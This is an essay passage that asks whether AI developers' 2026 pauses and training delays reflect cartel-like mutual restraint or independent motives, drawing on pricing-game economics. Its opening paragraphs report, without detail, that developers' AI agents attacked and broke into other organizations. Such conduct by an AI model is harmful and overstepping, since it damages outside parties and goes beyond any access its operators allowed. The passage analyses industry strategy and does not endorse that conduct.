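OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's halt to risky training environments and Meta's delay each followed security failures at the company itself. A developer whose agents attack other organizations has reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do, because it may face lawsuits and lose customers. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had repaired its defenses. A cement plant that closes for repairs during a boom likewise reduces supply without colluding.

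These failures also resulted partly from the capability jump itself, since weaker models could not have broken into other companies. A jump can therefore both raise the prize and cause a pause, even if the developers are not cooperating. An economist who counted pauses after each jump would see stronger restraint and might wrongly conclude that the threat of racing was sustaining it.

The February rewrite looks most like a breakdown, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behavior as the main reason. But the old pledge did not depend on what rivals did, so no threat of punishment was enforcing it. In the pricing game, a firm that keeps its price high whatever the others do soon loses its customers, in booms and slumps alike. Anthropic's explanation fits this problem better than a rise in the prize. The company also held back its strongest model in the same month that it weakened its commitment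 on paper, so the evidence from February is mixed.

The November delay is the best evidence against the idea that a larger prize ends restraint. Anthropic held back more than it had in September, even though progress was faster, Google was releasing models and no incident had forced the company to slow down. This would fit a model in which the danger from racing rises faster than the profit, and Amodei cited the growing danger as his reason. But the delay does not test whether restraint can survive when it depends on mutual threats, because Amodei did not make the delay conditional on what rivals did. He said that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

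Anthropic may have had other reasons to slow down. It was asking Congress for rules that would bind its competitors, and a company is more persuasive when it asks for a limit it has already accepted. Critics suspect that such rules would protect established developers from new ones. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, argues that a slowdown suits the developers because each new model costs more than the last, and because investors could more easily see how the companies would make a profit. If he is right, the developers have a joint profit to protect, as a cartel does.

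The share price does not show whether the delay was costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

The closest thing to an exchange between rivals was Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. It shows that one developer's restraint can draw a similar offer from another, at least when the measure is a small sacrifice compared with stopping work. No rival is known to have matched the delay in pretraining, which is a much larger one.

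Even if every case had depended on rivals, ten cases from one year could not isolate the effect of the prize. Capabilities, company valuations, security incidents and political attention all rose together in 2026, and there was no slump for comparison. The 1955 car price war had the same weakness as evidence, although Bresnahan could compare it with the quieter years on either side.

The record is also incomplete, which probably makes developers look more restrained than they are. Companies announce their pauses, but they have little reason to announce that they considered one and carried on. Those decisions are missing from the record, just as cartels that were never caught are missing from cartel data. If developers often press ahead quietly when the prize rises, the cases in the table overstate how well restraint holds.
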